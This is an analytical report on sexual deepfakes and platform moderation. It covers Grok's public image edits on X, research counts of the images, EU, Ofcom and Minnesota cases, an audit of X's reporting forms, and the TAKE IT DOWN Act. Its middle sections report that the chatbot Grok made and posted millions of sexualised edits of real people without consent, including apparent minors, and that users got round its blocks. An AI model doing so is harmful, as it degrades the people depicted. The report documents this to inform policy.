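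Acting sooner would have helped more than either kind of search block. If the post gathered views evenly, it had about 2.6 million after an hour. Deleting it then would have stopped the count there, and demoting it would have held the total to about 7 million if that cut later views by 90%. These totals are rough because real posts don't gather views evenly. A 17-hour delay would be well within the 48-hour limit that US law now sets.

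### X allows pornography and bans fakes

In 2024 X wrote its long-standing tolerance of pornography into its rules. People may post nudity and sex if they label it and everyone involved consented, and the policy explicitly includes AI-generated images. X hides labelled posts from users who are under 18 or haven't given a date of birth. A separate rule bans intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent, including pictures that put a person's face on somebody else's nude body.

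Since April 2023 X has also limited the reach of some posts that it thinks break its rules, a policy it calls "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". The policy first covered hateful posts and later other kinds of abuse. X can keep such a post out of search results, trends and recommendations, and it puts a notice on the post, so the poster learns about the restriction. TikTok tells people less when it bars a video from For You.

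Under X's rules a confirmed fake should come down, but one that X hasn't recognised looks like permitted adult content. Compare two posts, one by a performer who made an AI nude of herself and one by a man who made an AI nude of the classmate:

| What X could check | Performer's post | Fake of the classmate |
|---|---|---|
| Is it explicit? | Yes | Yes |
| Did AI make it? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the poster label it as adult content? | Yes | Yes |
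| Does it show a real person? | Yes | Yes |
| Did she consent? | Yes | No |

Software can help with the first four rows, but X's rules depend on the last one, and only the uploader has told X anything about it. By adding the label, he follows one of X's rules and gives the company less reason to look at his post.

Suppose people post 100,000 explicit AI images on X in a day, and 2,000 of them are fakes of women who didn't consent. Perfect detectors for nudity and for AI would flag all 100,000. If X deleted them all, as Instagram could, it would delete 49 permitted posts for every fake. X could instead require proof of consent before anyone posts explicit images of a real person, but that would burden every performer who uses the site, and X asks only for the label.

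### Grok starts answering in public

404 Media traced the Swift images to a group on the messaging app Telegram, so somebody had to make them with another company's tool and then upload them to X.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, removed those steps. xAI had owned X since March 2025. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok, in ordinary words, to put her in a bikini or less. Grok's account then posted the altered picture as a public reply.

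Grok's image-editing feature launched on 29 December, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes testimony from RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, that users could edit a picture and post it to X with one click.

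A reply appears under the photograph it answers, so if a woman had posted the photograph herself, the people most likely to see the fake included her own followers, who are often the people whose opinion matters most to her. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* lists Swift among Grok's targets, along with Sweden's deputy prime minister.

### How researchers counted the images

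Three groups tried to measure what Grok was posting. AI Forensics published its findings first, in early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of the images that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Its totals of about 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 of children became the best-known figures. The New York Times (2026) did its own review, covering nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and called its figure conservative.

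| Who counted | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; about 2% showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Posts by Grok | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images from about 4.6 million | 65%, or 3 million, sexualised men, women or children |

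AI Forensics reported shares only for its sample, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from its sample to all of X. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, then applied that share to the total of about 4.6 million images to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualised. Each sampled image therefore stands for about 231 images on X.

Sampling error has little effect on the main figure, because a 65% share in a random sample of 20,000 gives a margin of error of about 30,000 images either way. It has more effect on the figure for children, which is based on 101 sampled images and could range from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone.

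Mistakes in sorting the images could distort the results more than chance, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce them. If the AI wrongly flagged one in 500 of the other images as a sexualised picture of a child, it would add 40 false cases to the sample. The accuracy of the estimate for children therefore depends on how well those flags were checked.

The larger uncertainty is about consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the users' requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The total could therefore include images of women who were already wearing bikinis in the original photos, as well as edits that users requested of their own pictures. The later study by Fontana and colleagues suggests that few users asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves, but they collected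 their cases in February and March, when Grok's limits were different.

X was slow to remove the images. Of the 101 sampled images of children, 29 were still in public posts on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. If the sample was typical, about 6,700 such images were still up. According to Engadget, the researchers also found that an image stayed available at its direct web address after X removed the post, so anyone who had saved the address could still open it.

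### One company at every step

Other platforms rely on protections that start when someone uploads an image. Grok's images didn't need to be uploaded, and they were new, so they matched nothing in a hash bank.

X nonetheless had more information about these images than any platform has about an ordinary upload. It knew they were synthetic because its sister service had just made them. It had the original photograph, so it could usually tell that the person was real, and it had the user's request to alter it. X couldn't be certain about consent, but a stranger's request to undress a woman in a photo she had posted is strong evidence that she hadn't agreed.

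The high share of sexualised images would have made detection easier too. Fewer than 1% of the flags raised by the classifier in the earlier example were correct on ordinary uploads. On 10,000 Grok images, of which 6,500 are sexualised, the same classifier would catch 6,175 and wrongly flag 35, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct. Some of the flagged images would have been harmless, but refusing to make a picture is a much milder step than deleting a post, because nobody loses work they have already published.

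So X's incentives explain why the images kept coming better than the limits of detection do. Every altered picture was a post that could draw replies, views and arguments on a site that sells advertising and subscriptions, while the harm fell mostly on the people in the photographs.

Understaffing may have contributed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, a year that ended with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle, who studied how X assessed the risks, argues that the company removed Grok's guardrails or never built them because it prioritized speed, edginess and market value. This account of the company's motive is an inference, and xAI says it has zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity.

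Owning every step also gave the company an unusual ability to stop the deepfakes. X could delete copies of the Swift images but had no control over the tool that made them. With Grok, the company could decide to stop the tool from making deepfakes for any user.

### Paid users first, then blocks by country

X took that decision in stages. On 9 January it restricted image generation through Grok on the site to paying users, which meant it was selling the ability to make the pictures. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make them and tied each request to payment details, which makes abusers easier to trace.

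On 14 January, 16 days after the editing feature launched, X announced that Grok's account would no longer, for any user, including paying ones, edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. X also said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal.

Blocking by country depends on where the person making the request is, so a man in a country with no such law could still ask for a fake of a woman in Leeds. The laws also keep changing. According to Ofcom (2026), creating these images or asking for them became illegal in Britain only on 6 February, so a company that blocked only what each country's law prohibits would have allowed some requests there until then.

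The limits didn't end the problem. The cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed all date from after the limits came in. By July xAI had begun suing users who it says got round Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. The lawsuits may deter some people, but each one comes after somebody has made a fake.

### The European case covers the ranking as well

On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X also had to submit a special risk assessment before launching functions with a critical effect on its risk profile, and the Commission is checking whether it did.

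The Commission also extended a case it had opened in December 2023 to look further at how X handles the risks of its recommender systems. X had recently announced that it would switch to a Grok-based recommender system. The two cases cover both how the images were made and how X's recommender systems distributed them. Regulators in the other cases have paid much less attention to ranking.

X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentions Grok as a possible risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk. The duty to assess risk achieves very little if platforms can leave out a chatbot that posts on their own site. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X or a related system, though X could say that Grok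 is a separate service from another company.

The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. Any penalty would probably be challenged in court. The Commission had already fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and the US government has announced it will support the effort to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

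### Ofcom can investigate X but hardly Grok

Ofcom moved sooner, contacting X on 5 January and opening an investigation a week later. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, took proportionate steps to keep them away from users, and removed them quickly once it knew about them.

Britain's Online Safety Act mostly regulates search engines and services where users share things with each other, so it covers X. But Grok is also a separate app, and Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. If someone uses the app to make a fake and doesn't share it, the Act generally doesn't apply to the company unless the picture is pornographic, and even then its rules are about keeping children from seeing it. If they ask Grok on X for the same picture, the Act applies because other users can see the result. A separate investigation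 by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, covers the making of the images, since Grok has to process a photograph of the person depicted.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content, which still covers non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It had found that accounts X had not verified as belonging to adults could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography behind X's age gate, and X fixed this straight away. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom has stopped pursuing the duties to protect children from harmful content for now, without deciding whether X broke them.

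Narrowing the case seems reasonable, because the age-gate problem was not directly related to Grok and a smaller case should finish sooner. The case was still open at that update, nine months after it began, and Ofcom aimed to say more before the end of the year. Ofcom can impose a fine and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

### xAI against Minnesota

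Minnesota put the duty on the makers of the tools, in a law that followed testimony from women who, unlike Swift, were not famous. Three of them told legislators that a man they trusted had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of other women. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. A platform's ranking rules could do little for them because the man already knew them and had their pictures.

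Only one legislator voted against the bill. It took effect on 1 August 2026 and bars companies from letting people "nudify" a photograph. To nudify is to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it is that person's. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and the person shown can sue for damages.

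xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The company accepted that Minnesota has an interest in stopping people from sharing AI nudes of others without consent. Its objection, as Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, summarised it, is that the law covers far more than that:

- It has no exception for people who consent, or even for people who edit pictures of themselves.
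- It counts as intimate some body parts that people routinely show in public. Minnesota's definition includes the inner thigh.
- It doesn't protect a company that makes a good-faith effort to prevent such images.

xAI put satirical pictures of President Trump and of Musk in scant clothing into its complaint, to show what the ban might catch. The company argued that it would have to limit Grok's services in Minnesota, and that people there would lose satire and animated family photographs as a result, as MPR News' *Elon Musk's company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026) reported.

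xAI's strongest practical complaint is that the law doesn't protect good-faith efforts. If people in Minnesota made a million edits a year and Grok's safeguards failed once in 10,000, xAI would face up to $50 million in penalties for 100 violations. A company might sensibly switch the feature off. Lawmakers might be content with that, but people who edit ordinary photographs would lose the feature too.

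The state's main reply is that the law regulates a tool and doesn't restrict speech. Minnesota's lawyers quoted a court that had compared selling a device for bypassing copyright locks to selling lock picks, which is different from reading the books behind the door. They added that xAI can't assert its users' right to make such pictures when it forbids them to make any. Even if the law affects speech, they argued, it targets a harm and not an idea, so courts would ask only whether it serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If the law restricts speech because of its content, the state must pass strict scrutiny, a much harder test, by showing that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

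The comparison with lock picks fits an app that only undresses people in photos, but it fits Grok less well. Its editing tool also makes cartoons and repairs old photographs, and nobody can tell whether a particular use was illegal without looking at the picture.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns Grok but agrees with xAI's conclusion. He notes that in 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld an earlier state law against sharing private sexual images, applying strict scrutiny. That law survived because it covered only people who shared images intentionally and without consent, and it had exceptions for cases such as journalism and medical treatment. Masnick argues that the new law lacks those consent and intent requirements.

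Leaving consent out is practical because Grok can't check it, and an exception for users who say they have permission would be easy to abuse. TikTok avoids this problem with a broad ban on sexualised AI depictions. A private company may set such a rule for its own site, but a state that imposes one on everybody has to justify it under the First Amendment. Texas's narrower rule makes site and app owners liable if they knew that the person hadn't consented or if they failed to remove the image promptly once told. The EU's ban on nudification tools also allows for explicit consent and takes account of a company's safeguards.

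No court has settled the free speech question. Federal judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July and a longer one in September. He found that the company had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue, but he called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

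In the appeal, xAI said Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). While the hold lasts, Minnesota can't fine the company under this law if those protections fail, and a woman who finds a fake of herself on X has to start by reporting it.

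## Victims' reports: the copyright test on X and the 48-hour rule

In 2024, a woman who found a fake nude of herself on X could report it through the form for non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules ban, or the form for copyright infringement, which federal law obliges X to act on. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 images on X and tested both forms. X took down all 25 images reported as copyright infringement within 25 hours. The 25 reported as non-consensual nudity were all still up three weeks later.

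### Fifty posts from ten accounts

The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, used AI to make nude images of five invented women. They checked the faces with facial recognition software and reverse image searches, and kept only those that matched no real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, with identical hashtags and no other text.

The team waited at least ten days to give X a chance to find the images itself, and X removed none of them. They then reported the posts of five accounts through the nudity form and, about a week later, the posts of the other five through the copyright form. They reported each post separately, in the name of the woman it showed. The messages were nearly the same, except that in the nudity reports she wrote that the photo was of her, and in the copyright reports that she owned the copyright.

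| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts down within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Time until removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | None came down |
| What happened to the posters | X temporarily suspended all five accounts | Nothing |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

X's nudity policy was stricter on paper, since it called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posts such an image.

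X removed each woman's pictures within minutes of each other, so it may have made five decisions rather than 25. Even then, the result is hard to attribute to chance. If X handled each form's reports as five batches and picked five of the ten batches at random, the chance of its picking exactly the copyright ones would be 1 in 252.

The study's bigger limits come from what the researchers could safely post. Their accounts had about 34 followers each, and X might have noticed a fake with a million views whichever form the victim used. All five women looked young and white because the team wanted to keep race out of the comparison, so the results don't show how X treats reports from anyone else. The researchers also tested only one company, a year and a half before the law changed.

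It also matters that the women weren't real. X couldn't have known that from the pictures, but its nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. X might have dismissed the reports for that reason, though it never wrote back to ask for more information, as it did when the team sent a copyright notice with too little detail in an early trial.

### Was it right to post them?

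The university's ethics board decided that its rules didn't cover the study because it involved no human subjects. The researchers took that as a sign of how little such boards cover, and gave their own ethical reasoning. They couldn't ask X for permission without spoiling the test. They chose X over Reddit partly because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the images. They also acknowledged that AI models learn to make nudes from pictures of people who may never have consented.

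The copyright notices are harder to defend, since each was a legal declaration in the name of somebody who doesn't exist. The team argued that 25 notices add little to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year. The 50 posts drew about 400 views in total, on a site that allows pornography. The harm seems small compared with the value of learning that reports sent through a form meant for victims of sexual abuse got no response.

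### Why X answered one form and not the other

Li and colleagues think the difference is legal liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from copyright lawsuits. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a platform that receives a valid notice has to remove the material promptly or risk being sued. X's ban on non-consensual nudity was a company policy that nobody outside X could enforce.

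The study's lead author, Qiwei Li, said in an article by Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." By then a computing conference had accepted the study for publication in October 2026.

Legal backing is a plausible explanation, but the two forms also differ in how easily a moderator can check them. A copyright notice includes a link to the original, so the moderator can compare the two pictures. A nudity report depends on whether the person pictured consented, and the moderator has nothing to compare. X might have neglected the nudity reports because they were harder to judge.

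Difficulty doesn't easily explain why 25 reports went unanswered, though. A struggling team would have approved a few reports, rejected a few and asked questions about others. It looks more as if nobody was handling the form, as you would expect if X mainly staffed the team handling reports it could be sued for ignoring.

### Copyright is still a poor tool for victims

Many victims have followed the obvious advice to claim copyright. The same group studied how that works outside X in *A Law of One's Own* (2024, revised and presented at a conference in 2025). They used a public archive of removal requests that holds more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses. For a sample of recent notices, they used software to check every day whether the reported pages were still up and whether Google still listed them.

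According to the final version, websites removed only 5.39% of the reported pages within 48 hours, and the median page took more than 45 days to come down. Google was much faster, de-indexing more than half of the pages within 48 hours when the notice concerned private images rather than a performer's paid work. A typical page therefore stayed online for weeks after Google de-indexed it, and anyone who had the address could still open it.

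The archive mostly holds notices to large companies such as Google, so the researchers couldn't see when a victim had contacted the website itself. Some victims go to Google only after the website has ignored them, in which case the true wait was even longer.

The 5% for websites and the 100% for X are consistent, because legal pressure works on companies that the law can reach. X is a large American company that a copyright owner can sue, while the sites that people reported most often for private images were small. Many sites are also outside the United States, where an American copyright notice carries little weight.

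Copyright also fits the harm badly:

- **The wrong person may own it.** Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. If an ex-boyfriend took the nude, the rights are probably his. If someone made the classmate's fake from a picture that her friend took, the friend would have the claim on the original, and nobody can be sure who owns the fake.
- **The poster learns who complained.** A notice has to include the sender's name, street address and email address, and X passes these on. In the audit, X emailed the whole notice to the accounts it suspended. A woman who uses the copyright form against a stalker may be giving him her address.
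- **Each notice deals with one copy.** In a trial before the audit, the researchers posted the same picture twice from one account and reported one of the posts. X left the other up.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, 2025) studied how victims experience the reporting process. They describe the process as institutional betrayal, meaning that an organisation people depend on for protection adds to the harm.

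### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, gives nudity reports the legal force they lacked in the audit. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes, with a penalty of up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images on request.

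The text, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), sets out four things that a valid request must contain:

1. A signature, either from the person shown or from someone she has authorised.
2. Enough information for the platform to find the image.
3. A short statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information.
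4. Contact details.

A victim doesn't have to own the copyright to make a request under the Act, and the Act doesn't require the platform to pass her details to the poster. Meta has resisted taking reports from victims' friends because it can't tell whether they speak for the victim, but under the Act a request from anyone she authorises, including a friend, counts as much as her own.

The request has to concern an intimate image, though, and the Act uses the definition in a 2022 law, which covers bare genitals, a woman's bare nipples and sexual acts. The video of the woman in the tight dress would not qualify. The fake of the half-dressed classmate would qualify only if it showed her bare genitals or nipples, and I will assume from here on that it does.

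Once the platform has a valid request, it must remove the image "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The law firm Orrick, in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), points out that the law leaves "reasonable efforts" unclear. "Identical" is also vague, since a resized copy looks the same to a person but is a different file. A perceptual hash, the method StopNCII uses for photographs, would catch most resized copies.

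A new fake of the same woman isn't a copy, so she has to report it separately. Li told Hindi that the law still leaves victims to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear elsewhere.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, and its business guide puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. If X ignored 25 valid requests today, as it ignored 25 reports in the audit, it could owe about $1.3 million, counting each request as one violation. The Act doesn't let a victim sue the platform for missing the deadline. She can only complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

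### Does the Act cover search engines?

The Act applies to two kinds of service that are open to the public. The first kind, which includes social networks, video sites and messaging apps, "primarily" provides a forum for content that users post. The second kind regularly publishes, curates, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. Internet providers and email are exempt. Sites that mainly offer content they have chosen themselves are also exempt, unless they are of the second kind.

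The 48-hour rule doesn't list search engines among the services it covers or the ones it exempts. Google Search doesn't primarily provide a forum for users, because it links to pages that other people host. The wording about making intimate images available in the course of business seems to be meant for sites that deal in such images. A lawyer could argue that it covers Google Search too, but the same argument would cover almost any company that links to the open web. The FTC's guide lists social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms, but not search engines.

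The FTC wrote to Alphabet and Microsoft to remind them of their duties, but the letters don't settle whether search engines are covered, since Alphabet also owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, read the law as applying to each service separately, so Google Search wouldn't be covered just because YouTube is. They add that it's unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service", and National Law Review similarly warns that coverage may depend on hard questions, such as what kind of content is "primary".

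The better reading is that the Act doesn't cover ordinary web search. Google takes removal requests anyway, but under its own policy and with no legal deadline. The 1998 copyright law does apply to search engines, so a woman who took the original photograph herself may have a stronger legal claim against Google under that law than under the Act.

### Why demotion isn't enough

A platform can't meet the duty by demoting the image, because the Act requires it to "remove the intimate visual depiction" and a demoted post is still online. The platform also has less reason to be unsure by this point, since the woman has signed a request stating that the image shows her and that she didn't agree to it.

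But the platform has up to 48 hours to act, and most of the views may come in that time.

If an image's hourly views halve every 6 hours, they halve eight times in 48 hours, by which point the image has received 99.6% of the views it will ever get. If they halve every 24 hours, they halve only twice in that time, and the image has received 75% of its views. The share received in the first *t* hours is 1 − 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*), where *h* is the number of hours hourly views take to halve.

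In the faster case, even X's copyright process would have been too slow, because it took 20 hours on average and about 90% of the views would already have happened by then.

Suppose an image would get 10,000 views if nobody intervened, the woman reports it 6 hours after it goes up, and demotion cuts later views by 80%. The table shows the total views the image would get.

| What the platform does | Hourly views halve every 6 hours | Hourly views halve every 24 hours |
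|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removes it 48 hours after the report | 9,980 | 7,900 |
| Demotes it on receiving the report, removes it 48 hours later | 6,000 | 2,850 |
| Removes it on receiving the report | 5,000 | 1,590 |

In the faster case, a platform that takes the full 48 hours to remove the image obeys the law but prevents only 20 of 10,000 views. Demoting the image in the meantime prevents about 4,000.

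Real views don't fall this smoothly, and a post can spread widely days later if someone with a large following shares it. Li and colleagues cite research that online content peaks within about 30 hours and that popular hashtags lose attention after 17 hours, so the faster case is plausible for a post that spreads through a feed. An image that comes up in searches for a woman's name may instead get a few views a week for years, and removing it after 48 hours would prevent nearly all of them.

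Demotion would also help the classmate much less, because pupils share her pictures by link. If demotion cut later views by only 5%, total views in the faster case would still be about 9,730. In her case, the platform should hide the image as soon as it receives her request and check it afterwards.

Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, compared how seven major platforms handle victims' reports and found that the dominant ones keep a reported image visible while they verify the report. They criticise this for leaving victims unprotected in the meantime.

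A sensible compromise would be for a platform to hide an image when it receives a signed request, and to demote it when a bystander files an ordinary report. The signature gives the platform better evidence and someone to contact if the claim looks false.

### Shorter deadlines in India, and Britain's version

In February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to act on a complaint about an intimate image, including an artificially altered one, from 24 hours to two. In the example, 21% of the remaining views would happen within two hours of the report if hourly views halve every 6 hours, and 6% if they halve every 24. Two hours leaves almost no time to check a complaint, so a platform would have to remove the image first and check afterward. Britain has chosen 48 hours, like the United States, but Ofcom will enforce the limit alongside wider duties to prevent illegal images from appearing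 on a service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) contrasts Britain's approach, which builds on existing criminal offences, with the American one, which puts the crime and the removal duty in a single law. Britain's fines can also be much larger. The maximum is 10% of revenue, which for a company with $3 billion in revenue would equal the American penalty for about 5,650 violations.

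### False reports and the missing way back

The main criticism of the American law is that it will lead platforms to remove too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual imagery does serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

Critics note that a platform has 48 hours to remove a reported image, faces a large fine if it wrongly refuses, and is protected from legal claims if it removes a lawful post in good faith. Unlike copyright law, the removal part of the Act gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice procedure for contesting the removal and sets no penalties for knowingly false claims.

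Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is "shoot first, ask questions never." She worries that people will use false reports to silence trans people, sex workers who post their own work, and critics of the government. Trump gave critics some reason to worry when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online."

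The removal duty is also wider than the crime. The Act doesn't make it a crime to publish an image that is a matter of public concern, or one showing what the person voluntarily exposed in public, but the removal part doesn't repeat those exceptions. If a woman marches topless in a protest, a news outlet commits no crime by posting a photograph of her on Facebook. She could apparently still ask Facebook to remove it, and Facebook would have 48 hours to decide.

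Some of these objections have decent answers. Anyone who files a false request leaves a signature and contact details, which should deter some pranksters. The protection for good-faith removal applies only where the facts make it apparent that somebody published the image unlawfully, and platforms could already delete almost anything under their own terms, so it probably changes little. The Act doesn't stop a platform from offering an appeal. And in 2024, the audit found that X removed nothing.

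Fines matter more than the good-faith protection, and their effect depends on how likely they are. Suppose wrongly removing a post costs a platform $50 in appeals and lost goodwill. If refusing a valid request carries a 1% chance of a $53,088 fine, each such refusal costs $531 on average, and the platform will remove an image whenever the request has more than about a 9% chance of being valid. If the chance of a fine is 1 in 10,000, the average cost falls to about $5, and the platform will remove the image only when it is more than 90% sure the request is valid.

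So the same law could produce too many removals on a platform that fears the FTC and too few on one that doesn't. Pfefferkorn expects this, and thinks platforms close to the administration, X in particular, may face few consequences whatever they do. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities where people make and trade these images, also warns that enforcement could be selective because the law relies on a single agency.

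A 9% threshold may not be too low. If a missed deepfake is 20 times as bad as a wrongly removed post, as assumed earlier, a platform should remove anything with more than about a 5% chance of being abusive. By that standard, it should honour nearly every signed request, even if it faced no fine. The Act's most serious flaw is therefore its lack of an appeal process, because a rule designed to tolerate many wrongful removals needs a way to reverse them.

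The counter-notice process in copyright law would be a bad model for appeals against these removals. Under that process, a platform generally restores the material after a couple of weeks unless the person who complained goes to court. An abuser could send a counter-notice about a fake, and the victim would have to sue him to keep it down. It would be safer to leave the image down during the appeal and ask the poster for evidence of consent, which a performer with signed releases could provide quickly and an abuser could not.

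Even a quick appeal wouldn't fully undo the harm to a lawful post. In the example, if hourly views halve every 6 hours and someone falsely reports a performer's picture after 6 hours, she loses 4,980 of the 5,000 views still to come if the platform hides it for 48 hours, and about 4,000 if the platform demotes it. The earlier assumption that demotion harms a lawful poster only a tenth as much as removal looks too optimistic for posts whose views fall this fast. A platform could make up for some of the lost views by recommending a restored post as if it were new.

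### What the FTC has done since May

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can complain about a platform that ignores a valid request or provides no way to make one.

The law firm Wiley noted in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that the letters also asked for things the Act doesn't mention, such as a tracking number for every request. Tracking numbers are a good idea, since the women in the audit never heard back, but a platform without them isn't clearly breaking the law.

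The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools that they appeared to have no process for removal requests, and threatened them with the same penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. This is a fairly bold use of the law because it treats a site that makes the images as a platform that hosts them. In the warning letter, FTC staff say they have "reason to believe" the company is covered, which falls short of a formal finding.

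It's also a strange remedy, because a nudification site could comply by adding a form where women ask it to delete their pictures, and keep making new ones. Most of the women would never learn that the site had made pictures of them.

The FTC doesn't appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act. In September it was still collecting complaints, and published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October it announced *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a December event for librarians. Six months is not long for an investigation, so the agency may still be working on cases. Until it brings one, platforms have to guess how likely a fine is, and they treat doubtful requests based on that guess.

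In October the FTC sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail over intimate images. The FTC (2026) accused the company of misleading victims into thinking it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court temporarily halted its activities. According to Indicator, a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that adverts for paid services can push platforms' own free reporting forms down the search results.

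### Whether the forms work

Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May it had found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store, but the forms varied a lot:

| Service | What Indicator found |
|---|---|
| X | An option named after the Act, under "Private or non consensual content" |
| YouTube | A form for the Act on the web, but nothing in the app |
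| TikTok | A web form that covers explicit deepfakes even if the person shown agreed |
| Snap | No option for deepfakes in the app's reporting menus |
| Bluesky | A deepfake option, but only for people with an account |

Letting people report without an account matters because many victims don't use the service where the fake appears. The classmate in the bedroom picture has no account on the platform, and the FTC's guide advises companies to make reporting easy for people without one. On Bluesky, she would have to create an account to report the picture.

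Harlan and colleagues found the reporting process burdensome on most of the platforms they compared. Most platforms also disclosed little about what they had removed or what had happened to the people who posted it.

Neither review tested whether a report leads to anything. X had a visible form for non-consensual nudity in 2024, and all 25 reports sent through it failed. Judging consent is as hard now as it was then, so repeating the audit with X's new option would show whether the old form failed because it lacked legal force. The researchers couldn't reuse their invented women, because a request under the Act needs a signed statement from a real person. They would have to work with victims who agreed to have their own reports timed, using images of them that somebody had already posted.

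## What the transparency reports count

Until somebody repeats that audit, outsiders have to judge platforms mostly by the platforms' own figures. Large companies issue transparency reports once or twice a year, with totals for posts removed, accounts suspended and decisions appealed. The EU also makes platforms log their individual decisions in a public database. Neither source shows how many people saw a sexual deepfake before the platform acted.

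### Six companies and their categories

Harlan and colleagues found that only two of the seven platforms they checked, X and Reddit, clearly report NCII as a separate category. The table combines their review with the companies' global reports.

| Company and period | Closest category | Only NCII? | Synthetic images separate? | Demotions separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, January–June 2026 | Adult nudity and sexual activity | No | No | No |
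| TikTok, as of June 2026 | Adult sexual and physical abuse | No | No | No |
| Google Search, as of June 2026 | None for NCII | No | No | No |
| Snap, July–December 2025 | Sexual content | No | No | No |
| Reddit, January–June 2025 | Non-consensual intimate media | Yes | No | No |
| X, July–December 2024 | Non-consensual nudity | Yes | No | Mixed with removals |

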